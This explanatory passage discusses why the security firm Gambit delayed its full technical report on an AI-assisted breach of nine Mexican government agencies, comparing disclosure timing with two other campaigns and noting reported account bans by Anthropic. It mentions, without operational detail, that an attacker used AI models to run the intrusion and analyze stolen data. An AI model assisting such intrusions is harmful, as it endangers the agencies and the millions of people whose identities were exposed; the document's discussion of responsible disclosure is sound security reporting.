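Earlier in 2026, Gambit held back its full technical report on an attack on Mexican government bodies to give the affected organizations more time to respond. According to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, the intrusion ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. Gambit published the report on 10 April.

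| | Mexican agencies | Gambit case | NorForge case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known victims | Nine government organizations | At least 27 companies in six days | More than 100 companies |
| Latest known activity before the full report | About eight weeks earlier | Still running | A few days earlier |
| Warnings at publication | Victims had been given extra time to respond | Gambit had contacted many victims | NorForge and Reuters were working on them |

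Gambit delayed only the details of the attack. Bloomberg reported on the attack in February, and Gambit described it in a press release on 25 February, more than six weeks before the full report. The press release helped introduce the company to customers and investors. The full report contained more information that another attacker could have used. Gambit had recovered more than 400 attack scripts and 20 exploits tailored to known flaws, and publishing much about them before the agencies had repaired their systems would have been reckless.

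Waiting was easier to justify there than it would have been in September, because the known intrusion had ended and nine organizations are few enough to work with individually. In September, the retail campaign was still reaching new shops, and Gambit could not identify most of them in advance. It could privately warn only the victims it already knew, but a public description could help other shops look for the same signs.

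Anthropic reportedly disrupted the Mexican operation and banned the accounts involved. VPNCentral took this from Dark Reading, which cited Bloomberg, and found no public statement on the case from Anthropic or from OpenAI, whose model the attacker had used to analyze stolen data. The bans are therefore plausible but less well documented than the delay. They also came too late for many people, since Dark Reading reported that more than 195 million identities were involved.
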